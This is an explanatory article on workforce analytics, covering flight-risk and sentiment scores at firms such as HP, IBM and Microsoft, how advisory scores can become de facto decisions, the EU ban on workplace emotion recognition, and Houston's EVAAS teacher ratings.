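# When workforce analytics decide in practice, and how human judgement can stay in control

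## How a workforce score turns into a decision

Workforce analytics is software that turns data about employees into scores, labels, rankings or recommendations for managing them. Employers buy it from makers of personnel software, such as Workday, Oracle and SAP, or build their own. Managers can use the output in almost any decision about an employee, including raises, training places, warnings and dismissals. Employers usually call the output advice, and somebody signs the decision that follows. In some workplaces that person weighs the advice against what they know of the employee, while in others they sign without applying any judgement of their own.

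Most of these tools predict resignations, measure performance or gauge staff mood. Mekari's *Employee at Risk Overview* describes a typical attrition tool, which the Indonesian company sells to employers. The tool estimates each employee's percentage chance of leaving in the coming month and lists staff individually, with their profiles. An estimate of how likely an employee is to resign within a set period is called a flight-risk score.

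A performance tool scores how well, or how much, someone works. Twenty-six current and former Meta employees sued the company in July 2026 over its choice of whom to lay off. Mint's *Meta layoffs*, relaying a Reuters report, lists among the systems they describe a productivity score that software allegedly computed from keystrokes, screen activity, emails and browser history. Meta rejects the claims.

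Sentiment tools estimate mood from what staff write or say. CNBC's *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* (Field, February 2024) names these four companies among the customers of Aware, a startup whose software analyses messages on workplace apps such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aware's chief executive told CNBC that the software is "always tracking real-time employee sentiment", according to WRTV's *Is your company using AI to monitor you while you work?*

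The categories overlap in practice. Workday's *Attrition Prediction Methodology*, last updated in March 2024, explains how the company estimates attrition risk from staff surveys. The model's inputs include whether people would recommend their employer, whether they feel they are growing professionally, and how many of them answer the survey.

### From a personnel file to a personnel action

A hypothetical payroll clerk works at a company that uses Mekari's dashboard. She has been there two years, got a small raise last spring, came in late three times last month and has one written reprimand.

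Somebody has to decide which of these facts count. Mekari lists sixteen factors, including length of service, salary increases, overtime, time off, lateness, age, tax status and reprimands, though their weight differs between companies. The clerk's employer supplies the values, and some of these are already judgements, since one supervisor may issue a reprimand where another would not. Mekari also associates more time off with a higher risk of resignation, so an employee who is ill or has a new baby may seem likely to resign.

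Oracle's *How Voluntary Termination Is Predicted* describes how the model in a similar product works. The software collects a large set of attributes for every employee, looks for patterns that separate those who resigned from everyone else, and applies the patterns to current staff. If many people in one job and department have resigned, those who still do that job there get a higher predicted risk. Part of the clerk's score would therefore depend on whether her former colleagues resigned. The supplier also chooses whose departures to train the model on. Workday uses leaving behaviour across millions of survey data points in the database of Peakon, its survey product.

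Suppose the clerk's score is 52 per cent. How current that score is depends on how often the employer runs Oracle's process, which has no default schedule. Oracle recommends running it weekly where there are many hires and departures, and at least monthly elsewhere. Someone in the personnel department therefore determines whether the score reflects last week's raise yet.

A percentage is awkward to act on, so the software sorts it into bands. Mekari sets its cut-offs at 25, 50 and 75 per cent, which puts the clerk in "high risk". At 49 per cent, with practically the same file, she would have been "medium". Workday applies relative cut-offs to groups of employees instead of individuals, and labels a group "Severe" if its risk is in the top 10 per cent of the organisation. A relative cut-off can single out a group even when few people resign. If 2 per cent of a company's staff leave in a year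 and the highest-risk department stands at 6 per cent, that department could be labelled "Severe" although 94 of every 100 people in it would stay. Oracle similarly warns that the absolute risk of its own high-risk group may still be low.

The right cut-off depends partly on what the employer does with the label. In Mekari's example, if the model predicts that 100 people will resign and 80 of them do, its precision is 80 per cent. If 100 people resign and the model had picked out 70 of them, its recall is 70 per cent. A lower cut-off catches more of the future leavers but also flags more people who never meant to go. Such a false alarm harms the clerk if it leads to her losing a promotion, whereas an unnecessary raise only costs the company some money.

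The headline accuracy figure on a dashboard is little help with this choice. Mekari's figure counts correct predictions both of who resigns and of who stays. In a firm where 2 of 100 people leave each month, a model that predicted no resignations would therefore score 98 per cent.

Someone then has to choose which results to flag. In SAP's SuccessFactors, a widely used personnel system, the customer's own administrator selects the ratings that signal concern, and these appear in red, according to an SAP support note. Microsoft's *Alerts report attrition risk* describes a similar arrangement, in which the administrator chooses which employee attributes the alerts cover and the minimum group size, which is 20 respondents by default. A manager who opens the screen sees a red cell but not the choices behind it, some made by the supplier and some by a colleague in another department.

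The manager's response to the score is the least standardised step. A flight-risk score is meant to help the employer retain people. Oracle suggests that an employer look at factors such as grade or location when a strong performer seems likely to leave. But *Dangers using predictive analytics to gauge employee flight risk*, from SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, warns that managers may not offer training to people whom the software marks as flight risks, even though chances to grow are a major reason why people stay. If the clerk misses her course for that reason and resigns in the spring, the records will show a correct prediction, but not that the label contributed to her resignation.

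### When advice settles the outcome

The clerk's manager drew up the course list under their own name, and nobody announced that a machine had made the decision. A de facto decision is an output that is officially advice but settles the outcome, because the people who handle it next do not change it on the merits.

The Meta lawsuit depends on this distinction. The complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), alleges that the company did not draw up its list through the "considered judgment of managers who knew the work". Meta responds in Fortune's *Meta workers sue over AI layoff math* (2026) that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". Signatures on the dismissals would not resolve this, since a manager can sign a list without adding anything to it. Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs in July but,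 as the plaintiffs quote him in Mint, may reconsider on further evidence about "whether and how AI was used". The law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* describes a further injunction as still possible on that evidence.

Courts and legislatures have their own tests of human involvement, such as the European one that judges applied to Uber's fraud flags and the one in California's new law on automated discipline and dismissal. There is also a test that needs no legal definition. Hold the employee's file fixed, change only the score, and see how often the outcome changes. In symbols, the influence of the score is

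P(action | adverse score, file) − P(action | favourable score, same file)

where P stands for probability and the bar means "given". Suppose an employer shows the clerk's file to 200 managers and asks whether to promote her. By lot, half of them see "high risk" beside her name and half see "low risk". If 70 of the 100 managers who saw "high risk" turn her down, and 20 of the 100 who saw "low risk" do so, the influence is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. At zero, the score makes no difference to the outcome. At one, it decides every case and the rest of the file might as well be blank. There is no natural point in between at which advice becomes a de facto decision, though a value of 0.9 would be hard to reconcile with the word "advice".

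A large value shows that the score influences decisions, but it does not show that those decisions are wrong. The software may draw on data that the file leaves out, and a manager who defers to a well-tested score can be acting sensibly. To find errors, an employer needs to compare the prediction with a separate fact, such as who resigned among the people whom managers left alone. If managers ignore the score entirely, its influence is zero, but they may still decide badly.

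The test is also hard to run outside an experiment, because nobody sees the same employee with both scores. An employer can come close by comparing many people just above and just below a cut-off, like the clerk at 52 per cent and a colleague at 49, whose files should be similar on average. And the file has to be free of the score's earlier effects. If last year's "high risk" label led to a poor appraisal that is now in the file, a test that holds the file fixed will understate the software's effect.

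### Why a low override rate proves little

Employers are more likely to have the override rate, which is easier to collect. It is the share of the system's recommendations that human reviewers depart from. A rate near zero doesn't reliably indicate rubber-stamping, nor does a modest rate reliably indicate healthy scrutiny.

If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, each with only two possible outcomes, an ideal reviewer finds the five mistakes and overrides them. Another reviewer overrides five cases at random without opening the files. The log shows five overrides for each reviewer. But on average, the random reviewer corrects only 0.25 mistakes and reverses 4.75 correct recommendations, which leaves 9.5 of the 100 final decisions wrong.

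| Reviewer | Overrides per 100 cases | Wrong final decisions, on average | Influence of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Overrides five at random | 5 | 9.5 | 0.90 |
| Reaches the right answer from the file alone | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The random reviewer does more harm than no reviewer at all, and the log cannot tell that person from the ideal one. The changed-score test can. If the score turns adverse, the random reviewer acts on it 95 times in 100, and if it turns favourable, acts only 5 times in 100. The ideal reviewer reaches the same answer either way. (The table assumes that the file holds enough to get every case right, which real files often don't.)

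The log also omits people whose cases never come up for review. In WorkLife's *Most managers use AI for their top personnel decisions*, Cleo Valeroso, an executive at AI Squared, which helps organisations adopt AI, describes this problem in hiring. Software produces a list of ten candidates, the list becomes the shortlist, and no one asks how it was made. A recruiter who then debates those ten may record many overrides, but the log will not include the candidates the software left out.

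Valeroso also says that managers who do not understand a tool "tend to just trust the process". That is one practitioner's impression, from a company with something to sell, but it describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The manager who looks up every employee in red and none of those in green risks both errors. Anchoring is different because it can affect even people who do check. Someone who sees a number before forming a view tends to end up closer to that number than they otherwise would. A manager who would have rated the clerk 4 out of 5 from her file alone might see the software's 2, read the whole file with care, and settle on 3. Automation bias and anchoring would both increase the score's influence, but so would justified trust in a good tool. One way to study how reviewers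 respond is to run experiments in which recruiters judge candidates with and without a recommendation.

### How common the tools are

The broadest figures come from an OECD employer survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*). The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90 per cent of the US managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79 per cent across the four European countries and was 40 per cent in Japan.

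These totals need careful interpretation because the OECD counted fifteen uses of software, many of them routine, such as allocating work schedules and recording work time. Software could count even if it didn't involve AI or only collected data without processing them. The OECD itself attributes the high totals to its broad definition. The fifteen uses don't include flight-risk prediction, but they do include monitoring the "content or tone" of conversations, calls or emails, which is similar to sentiment analysis.

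In the United States, 90 per cent of firms use evaluation tools, compared with an average of 35 per cent in the four European countries and 11 per cent in Japan. These tools are used to set targets, keep leaderboards, reward good performance or sanction poor performance. Across all six countries, tools for sanctions were less common (14 per cent) than tools for rewards (23 per cent). OECD's *AI and work* found that 76 per cent of American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen tools, while managers in Europe usually reported three to five.

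Managers mostly liked the tools' effect on their own work, and 60 per cent thought the tools improved their decisions. But among those who used the tools, 28 per cent cited unclear accountability when a decision goes wrong, and 27 per cent cited an inability to follow the software's logic. A manager who cannot follow that logic has little basis for deciding when to depart from a recommendation.

A widely reported commercial poll asked how often software makes the final decision, which the OECD did not ask. Resume Builder, a job-seekers' website, commissioned the online survey of 1,342 American managers in June 2025 and published the results in *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired*. About 65 per cent of the managers used AI at work, and 94 per cent of those used it in decisions about the people who report to them. Within that group, 78 per cent said they used it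 to determine raises, 77 per cent promotions, 66 per cent layoffs and 64 per cent terminations. Five per cent let AI make decisions without human input all the time, and another 16 per cent did so often.

Those percentages are shares of the managers who already use AI to manage people. The 21 per cent who let it decide always or often make up about 13 per cent of everyone polled. The poll also relies on managers' own reports, and its use of the term "AI" is loose. The most popular tool by far was ChatGPT, followed by Microsoft's Copilot, and the uses ranged from writing training materials to choosing whom to dismiss. A manager who asks a chatbot to reword a dismissal letter could plausibly tick the same box as one who asks it whom to dismiss. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of managers highlights the widespread use and potential risks* (2025), a commentary for employers, begins its account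 with "If a recent survey is to be believed". A newer poll, *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off*, which ResumeTemplates.com commissioned in July 2026, has an even narrower base because it included only managers who already used AI at work.

Nearly all the managers in the Resume Builder poll said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation. But managers have to look at a case before they can disagree, so many recommendations could still become decisions in practice without any review.

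## Resignation and sentiment scores at Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Microsoft

In 2011 Gitali Halder and Anindya Dey, two data scientists at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP), set out to predict which of the company's more than 330,000 employees would resign. Most public information about their system comes from Eric Siegel, a consultant on predictive analytics, who quotes Halder in *Predictive Analytics* (2013), an article for INFORMS, a society of operations researchers.

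Halder and Dey collected two years of data on salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations, and on whether each employee had quit. They then used software to find which combinations were typical of people who left. Higher pay, more frequent raises and better ratings were all associated with a lower risk of quitting. Promotions were also associated with a lower risk across HP as a whole, but in the team of about 300 people who managed the pay of HP's salespeople, employees with more promotions were more likely to quit unless the promotions came with a larger raise.

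HP sent the scores only to a few high-level managers, who could see only their own subordinates' scores, according to AIHR's *Predictive Analytics in Human Resources*, a training company's guide. Most employees did not know the scores existed. Halder said HP had not designed the model "to penalize the employees" and wanted managers to make changes that would persuade people to stay. Restricting access kept the scores from colleagues and junior supervisors, but senior managers have the most say over promotions and redundancies. Employees who do not know about a score also cannot point out errors in it.

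Siegel reports that the 40 per cent of employees with the highest scores included 75 per cent of those who would quit. That is almost twice as many as a random 40 per cent would include, but many of the high scorers still stay. If 10 per cent of staff resigned (an assumed rate, since Siegel gives none for the whole company), about 19 in 100 high scorers would leave, compared with about 4 in 100 of everyone else.

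HP's claimed results are harder to interpret. Turnover in the sales pay team had been 20 per cent in some regions and fell to 15 per cent. Even if the higher rate had applied to all 300 people, the fall would amount to about 15 fewer departures a year. Siegel describes no comparison team that worked without the scores, and regions with unusually high turnover often see it fall anyway. The widely repeated figure of $300 million was an estimate of potential savings. Siegel's *HP Piloted Program to Predict Which Workers Would Quit* reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that describes the system as a pilot and ties the $300 million to a companywide rollout. All these figures come from HP, and no outside check of them appears to be public.

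### IBM's 95 per cent

IBM made a bolder claim but gave less detail. At a CNBC event in New York on 2 April 2019, its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said an IBM tool was about 95 per cent accurate at identifying employees who were about to quit. She also said it had helped IBM save $300 million by keeping staff, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's 'predictive attrition program' can identify employees about to quit*. The sum matches HP's, but Rometty was describing money already saved.

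Arkansas Online's *IBM predicts who's about to quit* (2019) gives the fullest account of the tool and puts its prediction window at six months. In it, Diane Gherson, IBM's head of personnel, said the tool considered thousands of factors, including time in the job, recent promotions, and how someone's pay compared with that of others inside and outside the company. Global HR Community's unsigned page *Flight risk at IBM* also lists a measure of staff sentiment called Social Pulse, based on the theory that people thinking of leaving use social media less. Gherson did not mention this measure among her examples, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

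Business Review noted at the time that Rometty did not disclose how the tool made its predictions. The press reports also do not include how many people it flagged or how many of those stayed. Brian Kropp of the research firm Gartner, which had IBM as a client, told Arkansas Online that the accuracy of such systems was "still somewhat unknown", though he thought them better than a manager's guess. His colleague Helen Poitevin told SHRM that she doubted suppliers' claims of 90 per cent accuracy or more, and that 70 or 80 per cent was a more usual aim.

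Even a sound test from 2019 might soon have become outdated. Lewis (2021) pointed out in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that the pandemic had changed why people stay in or leave a job, and a model trained on earlier resignations would have reflected the earlier reasons.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Like the accuracy figure on Mekari's dashboard, IBM's 95 per cent means little without knowing how many people leave. In a hypothetical company with 10,000 staff, 1,000 will leave within the year. Its model correctly flags 80 per cent of the leavers (800 people) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 9,000 who will stay (900 people). Of the 1,700 people flagged, 47 per cent will leave, and the model misses the other 200 leavers.

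This model correctly classifies 800 leavers and 8,100 stayers, so its accuracy is 89 per cent. A model that flagged nobody would be 90 per cent accurate. If only 5 per cent of staff left, flagging nobody would be 95 per cent accurate, the figure IBM announced. IBM's tool evidently did flag people, but the figure alone does not show that it was good at identifying leavers.

The share of flagged people who really leave (the model's precision) follows from three numbers:

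precision = (c × b) / (c × b + w × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of staff who leave, c is the share of leavers the model flags, and w is the share of stayers it wrongly flags. In the table, c is always 80 per cent and w is always 10 per cent, so only b varies.

| Staff who leave, of 10,000 | People flagged | Flagged people who leave | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
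| 2,000 | 2,400 | 67% | 88% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 47% | 89% | 90% |
| 500 | 1,350 | 30% | 89.5% | 95% |
| 200 | 1,140 | 14% | 89.8% | 98% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the model's accuracy barely changes, but the share of flags that are correct falls from two in three to one in seven. A supplier could therefore test a product at a firm with high turnover, sell it to one with low turnover and quote the same accuracy to both.

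IBM's claim could be read more generously to mean that the tool caught 95 per cent of the leavers and correctly cleared 95 per cent of the stayers. If 5 per cent of staff left, it would then flag 475 leavers and 475 stayers in every 10,000 employees, so half of the flags would still be wrong. *Mitigating Attrition* (2025), a proposal for building such models, recommends measures like precision and recall, along with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how the two trade off as the cut-off for flagging changes.

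A model with 47 per cent precision can still be useful. In the company of 10,000, flagged employees are nearly five times as likely to leave as the average employee, and about twenty times as likely as those the model did not flag. A manager can use the flags to decide whom to invite for a career talk, because the 900 people flagged by mistake would lose half an hour at most, rather than a promotion.

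### Decisions that leave no record

A flight-risk score can change how a manager treats someone without anybody making a formal decision. If the payroll clerk's manager leaves her off the list for a course, the company's records will show who went, but probably not who was passed over or why.

The same can happen with pay and promotion. A manager may give a flagged employee a 2 per cent rise when she would otherwise have had 4, or never recommend her for a senior post. Redundancies leave a written record, but it may not give the real reasons. A manager who has to cut two posts from a team of ten might pick a colleague the software predicts will leave by summer anyway, and give "skills mix" as the reason on the form.

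The software did not recommend the manager's action in any of these cases, so there was no recommendation to override and the override rate cannot reveal the problem. The changed-score test for a de facto decision still works in principle, but only if the employer keeps a list of everyone who was eligible for the course, the raise or the promotion. The employer could then check whether flagged people were chosen less often than similar colleagues.

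Specialists expect managers to behave this way. Poitevin told SHRM that a manager "can never un-know that information". In SHRM's *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks*, Scott Mondore, who runs an analytics consultancy, says managers might resent a flagged employee, cut the person's training or try to fire them, or might go out of their way to keep them with money and perks. These are warnings, and neither specialist names an employer where a score led to a dismissal or lost training. The accounts of HP and IBM don't describe such a case either.

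IBM described helping some flagged employees but not others. Gherson told Arkansas Online about a software engineer the tool had flagged. The engineer had been promoted more slowly than three women who graduated from the same university programme, and her manager did not know that she was comparing herself with them. IBM gave her more mentoring and more demanding assignments, and she stayed. Low performers and people with less valuable skills did not necessarily get the same response. Gherson told SHRM that the "very high-touch" treatment was for those whose skills would be in demand.

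This is a documented use of a flight-risk score to allocate raises, recognition and promotions. An employer may have good business reasons for it, and not giving someone an extra raise is different from taking away a course they would otherwise have had. But the people who were passed over would have had trouble finding out that these rewards were available. The approach is still recommended. In UNLEASH's *Ask The Analyst* (2026), a feature for personnel executives, two of the four analysts advise concentrating on the people whose departure would hurt the business most.

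### How a prediction can make itself come true

Flagging employees as likely to leave can lead to their resignation, as it did for the payroll clerk who missed her course. In the company of 10,000, 900 of the 1,700 people flagged were going to stay. Suppose managers hold back training and raises from flagged staff, and 90 of those 900 resign as a result. At the end of the year, 890 flagged people have left instead of 800. The model is no better than before, but its precision has risen from 47 to 52 per cent and its recall from 80 to 82 per cent, because the 90 resignations caused by its flags count as correct predictions.

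The next version of the model is then trained on these records, in which the 90 extra leavers appear as ordinary resignations. Whatever they had in common becomes a stronger sign of risk. If missed staff training is one of the inputs, the model will learn that people who miss training tend to leave. This is now true, and it will raise the score of the next employee whose manager leaves them off a course.

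Good treatment, by contrast, lowers the measured precision. If managers use the flags to help people, and 200 of the 800 genuine leavers decide to stay, only 600 of the 1,700 flagged people leave and precision drops to 35 per cent. An employer that judges the model by its precision would conclude that it had got worse in the year when it did the most good. Both effects can also occur at once and partly cancel out, so precision measured after managers have seen the scores is a poor guide to the model's quality.

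This is an inference from how such models learn, and nobody has shown that it happened at HP or IBM, but the conditions for it do exist. According to an article in McKinsey Quarterly, the consultancy McKinsey updates its own retention algorithm every six months while intervening to keep staff who are "at risk". Unless it excludes those people's records, each new version learns partly from employees whom the firm treated differently because of the previous version. An employer can measure the effect by hiding the scores of a randomly chosen tenth of its staff from all managers. Resignations in that group show how well the model predicts when nobody acts on its scores.

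### Who will leave, and who could be persuaded to stay

Even a perfect forecast of who will resign would not tell a manager whom to help. For that the employer needs to know what difference the help makes, which statisticians call uplift:

uplift = P(stays | gets the help) − P(stays | does not get it)

Suppose one engineer has an 80 per cent chance of leaving because her partner has taken a job abroad, and a raise would lower this to 75 per cent. A colleague has a 40 per cent chance of leaving because he feels underpaid, and the same raise would lower this to 15 per cent. A flight-risk score ranks her above him, but the raise would reduce his chance of leaving by 25 percentage points and hers by only 5.

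Companies have used this idea on customers. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) applies it to a large insurer's campaign to keep its policyholders. The aim is to find customers who will stay only if contacted, and to avoid spending money on those who will switch anyway. Uplift can also be negative. George LaRocque, an analyst quoted by SHRM, worries that an awkward conversation with an employee about whether they plan to quit could prompt them to leave.

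Research on employee attrition sometimes confuses predicting who will resign with estimating uplift, the effect of an intervention on whether they stay. Mohiuddin, Welke and colleagues (2023), in *Retention Is All You Need*, built a system that lets personnel staff change an employee's details and watch the prediction change. They conclude that adjusting the dominant features can turn attrition into retention. *How to make them stay?* (2023) looks for the smallest set of changes that would reverse the prediction for a whole group. But a change that alters the prediction may not alter an employee's decision. If people with long commutes resign more often, entering a shorter commute lowers the score. It doesn't follow that moving someone to a nearer office would keep them, since long commutes may just be common among people who took distant jobs because local ones were scarce.

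HP's finding about promotions has the same weakness. Frequent promotion without a matching raise may have led people to leave the sales pay team, or the people who were promoted often may have been the ones other employers wanted to hire. A raise is clearly the remedy in the first case, but in the second it might have to be very large to make any difference.

A fair test would choose at random which flagged employees get help. The company of 10,000 could offer mentoring to 850 of its 1,700 flagged employees and not to the other 850. If 400 of those without mentoring and 340 of those with it resigned, the mentoring kept about 60 people. The public accounts of HP's and IBM's savings describe no such comparison. Without one, nobody can tell whether IBM's engineer stayed because of the mentoring or would have stayed anyway. The follow-up also has to be long enough to catch later resignations.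 Cheney Hamilton, an analyst at Bloor Research, argues in UNLEASH that employees who are talked into staying tend to leave within six to twelve months anyway, though she names no study.

### Microsoft's Productivity Score and reporting by group

Microsoft's Productivity Score, which drew heavy criticism in November 2020, measured how much an organisation's staff used Microsoft's office software and made no predictions. It gave the organisation a score from 0 to 800, the sum of eight categories worth up to 100 points each. Five categories covered behaviour, such as communication, meetings and teamwork, and three covered the condition of devices, networks and apps.

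The controversy was over the data on individuals behind the total score. Wolfie Christl, a researcher at the Viennese institute Cracked Labs, pointed out that employers could see, for example, on how many days someone had sent emails or used the chat. ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash* quotes a description of the product as a "full-fledged workplace surveillance tool". Christl's posts date from 24 November, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft makes privacy changes to its Productivity Score software as concerns arise*.

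A week later Microsoft (2020) gave in and announced in a blog post that it was removing users' names from the product entirely. Its vice president Jared Spataro acknowledged that the preview version had shown those names beside users' actions over 28 days, and said that the five behavioural measures would from then on cover only the organisation as a whole. He also wrote that the product "was never designed to score individual users". That may well be true of the 0-to-800 score, but a manager could still rank people using a table of their names and activity. Days spent sending email are also a poor measure of work, since someone who settles matters by phone would look idle.

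The change made it much harder to use this product against a particular person. Microsoft did keep device identifiers in the three technical measures so that support staff could fix faults. Where each employee has their own laptop, a device identifier can point to a person, but these measures show the state of the machine and its connection, not how often someone used the chat.

Many specialists recommend reporting resignation and sentiment scores only for groups. Poitevin and LaRocque both want employers to report flight risk this way. Culture Amp, a company that runs staff surveys, typically combines results from at least 15 people. Its product manager Toby Roger told SHRM that the reason is practical as well as ethical, because people who expect management to see their answers tend to give empty ones or not respond at all.

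A minimum group size may not keep individual answers private. Suppose a team of 20 has an average satisfaction score of 3.50 out of 5, which makes 70 points. One member transfers out, and the next report gives an average of 3.63 for the remaining 19, or 69 points. If nobody else changed their answer, anyone who compares the two reports can work out that the person who left had scored 1, even though both groups were above Culture Amp's minimum of 15. The same subtraction works if a manager can filter one report in two ways, such as with and without a department's part-time staff. Group figures also reveal individual answers when everyone in the group gives the same one.

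Results for small groups are also statistically unreliable. In a team of 15, a single resignation adds almost 7 percentage points to the turnover rate, so the rate can become alarming because one person moved to another city. Using larger groups reduces both problems but makes the results less useful to the manager of a small team, who most needs to know what is wrong there.

Individual scores can exist even when an employer reports only by group. The method in *Mitigating Attrition* first predicts each employee's chance of leaving and then adds up the results by team, department or location. An employer that promises to report only by group therefore still has to decide who can open the individual scores and when to delete them. A group label can also do harm without identifying anyone. If a director cuts the training budget of a department marked as high risk, everyone in it loses out,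 including those who never thought of leaving.

Reporting by group also has a drawback, because IBM could not have offered its engineer mentoring based on a departmental average. When the likely remedy applies to a whole team, such as better pay scales or a different manager, the group figure is enough and an individual score mainly adds risk. To help individuals, an employer could ask all staff about their plans and ambitions instead of relying on a score.

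### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

The European Union has gone further than reporting rules for sentiment software that infers people's emotions. Its AI Act has prohibited such AI systems in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), a law firm's analysis, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

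The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or way of moving, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. That includes faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. An employer may not use AI to infer that an employee is angry from how she types, but the ban does not stop it from inferring this from the words she typed. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

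Within those limits the Commission reads the ban broadly, applying it to job applicants and people on probation as well as established staff. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, though it may track its customers' anger. The Commission also rules out software that monitors a team's emotional tone from the voices and images in its video calls, even when the purpose is to prevent conflict. Software may detect that someone is smiling, but it may not infer from this that they are happy.

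The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and the Commission says employers may not use it to look for burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, so an employer cannot rely on it to catch thieves. Measuring stress may be allowed where a lapse would be dangerous, such as in work with hazardous machinery or chemicals, but the employer may not then use the data to judge performance. Fatigue counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so systems that warn tired drivers can be allowed.

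The Commission also allows emotion recognition for an employee's own training, if personnel staff do not see the results and the results do not affect promotion or the working relationship. Technology's Legal Edge notes that this exemption does not appear in the Act, and gives the example of software that analyses sales calls. An employer may say that the software is only for coaching, but if weak sellers also drop down a leaderboard and earn less commission, it will struggle to prove that the emotional analysis played no part in decisions about them. This is another case of an unrecorded decision, but here the employer bears the risk of having no record.

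The ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* considers it unclear whether the ban applies to software that detects from an employee's expression in video calls that they intend to resign. The Commission's guidelines say that the ban should be understood to include intentions, which favours the employee, but no court has to follow them.

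The EU ban on emotion recognition at work covers some suppliers' products but not others. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, from April 2025, lists HireVue, Cognisess, Emotiv and Cogito among the companies that have developed tools to read mental or emotional states from data such as facial expressions, speech and brain activity. Using such tools to infer the emotions of staff in the EU would now generally be illegal unless an exception applied. The ban, as the Commission reads it, would not cover Aware's analysis of workplace messages, because that relies on text. It also would not cover Microsoft's old Productivity Score, which counted activity and inferred no emotions.

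There is little good evidence that these products work. The AI Act cites the "limited reliability" of emotion recognition, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. The analyses from 2025 describe products and legal risks, but they report no workplace trial that compared a tool's reading of employees' moods with how those employees said they felt. Text analysis escapes the ban because of the kind of data it uses, not because anyone has shown it to be more accurate. Even colleagues can find it hard to interpret a sarcastic comment such as "great, another reorganisation".

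Other law still applies to text. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls under the EU's general data protection rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and stressed that employees are in a weak position towards their employer. An authority could apply similar reasoning to chat messages. That may soon also matter for resignation scores, because *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (2024) suggests using language models to analyse the tone and recurring themes of employees' writing for signs that they may leave.

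## Houston's test-based scores for teachers

The Houston Independent School District, the largest in Texas, had written internal rules on how managers should use teachers' scores, and these became evidence when the teachers' union sued. The public accounts of HP and IBM contain no such rules. The main source is the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) by Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*.

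### What the score estimated

The district bought its scores from the software company SAS, which calculated them with its Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). According to *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System* (Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, 2012), the district signed the contract in 2007, at about $500,000 a year, and first used the scores to award bonuses. Value-added models use annual standardised tests to estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' progress, according to Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?* (2020). The models allow for pupils' earlier results and often for their backgrounds. SAS relied on the earlier results, arguing that these already account for background.

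EVAAS compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone might have moved it:

Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

Teachers with an index of 2 or more received the rating "well above", and those under −2 received "well below". Teachers between −1 and 1 showed "no detectable difference" from the average.

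Because the index divides a teacher's result by its standard error, the number of pupils matters. Suppose two teachers' classes both fall 3 points short of average growth. The first teacher has many pupils with usable test records and a standard error of 1.2, so her index is −2.5 and she is rated "well below". The second has few such pupils and a standard error of 3.5, so her index is −0.86 and she is rated as not detectably different from average. Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, found this pattern in Houston's data. The National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, by the teachers' other expert, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, reports that teachers with few linked pupils overwhelmingly landed in the middle category.

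A teacher could not work out her own score because SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. She would also have needed the test records of every pupil in the statewide comparison, but she could see at most those of pupils at her own school. Rothstein, who had far better access, read the code under a strict protective order on a laptop in the office of SAS's lawyer, and he still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to. According to Phi Delta Kappan, a magazine for educators, few of the officials who bought EVAAS knew enough statistics to challenge the company's claims.

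### A target for removing low scorers

From 2012 to 2014, half of a teacher's appraisal depended on pupils' progress, which the district measured with EVAAS wherever it could. The other half covered teaching practice and professional conduct, which appraisers judged partly by watching lessons.

In October 2012 the district made insufficient growth "as reflected by value-added data" a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. In the same year it set a goal of removing at least 85 per cent of teachers rated ineffective. The school board's monitoring system defined "ineffective" by the EVAAS score alone, with a cut-off of −2.00. A teacher who scored below that counted towards the target even if her principal had watched her teach and thought her excellent. The district also evaluated principals on whether it met the goal.

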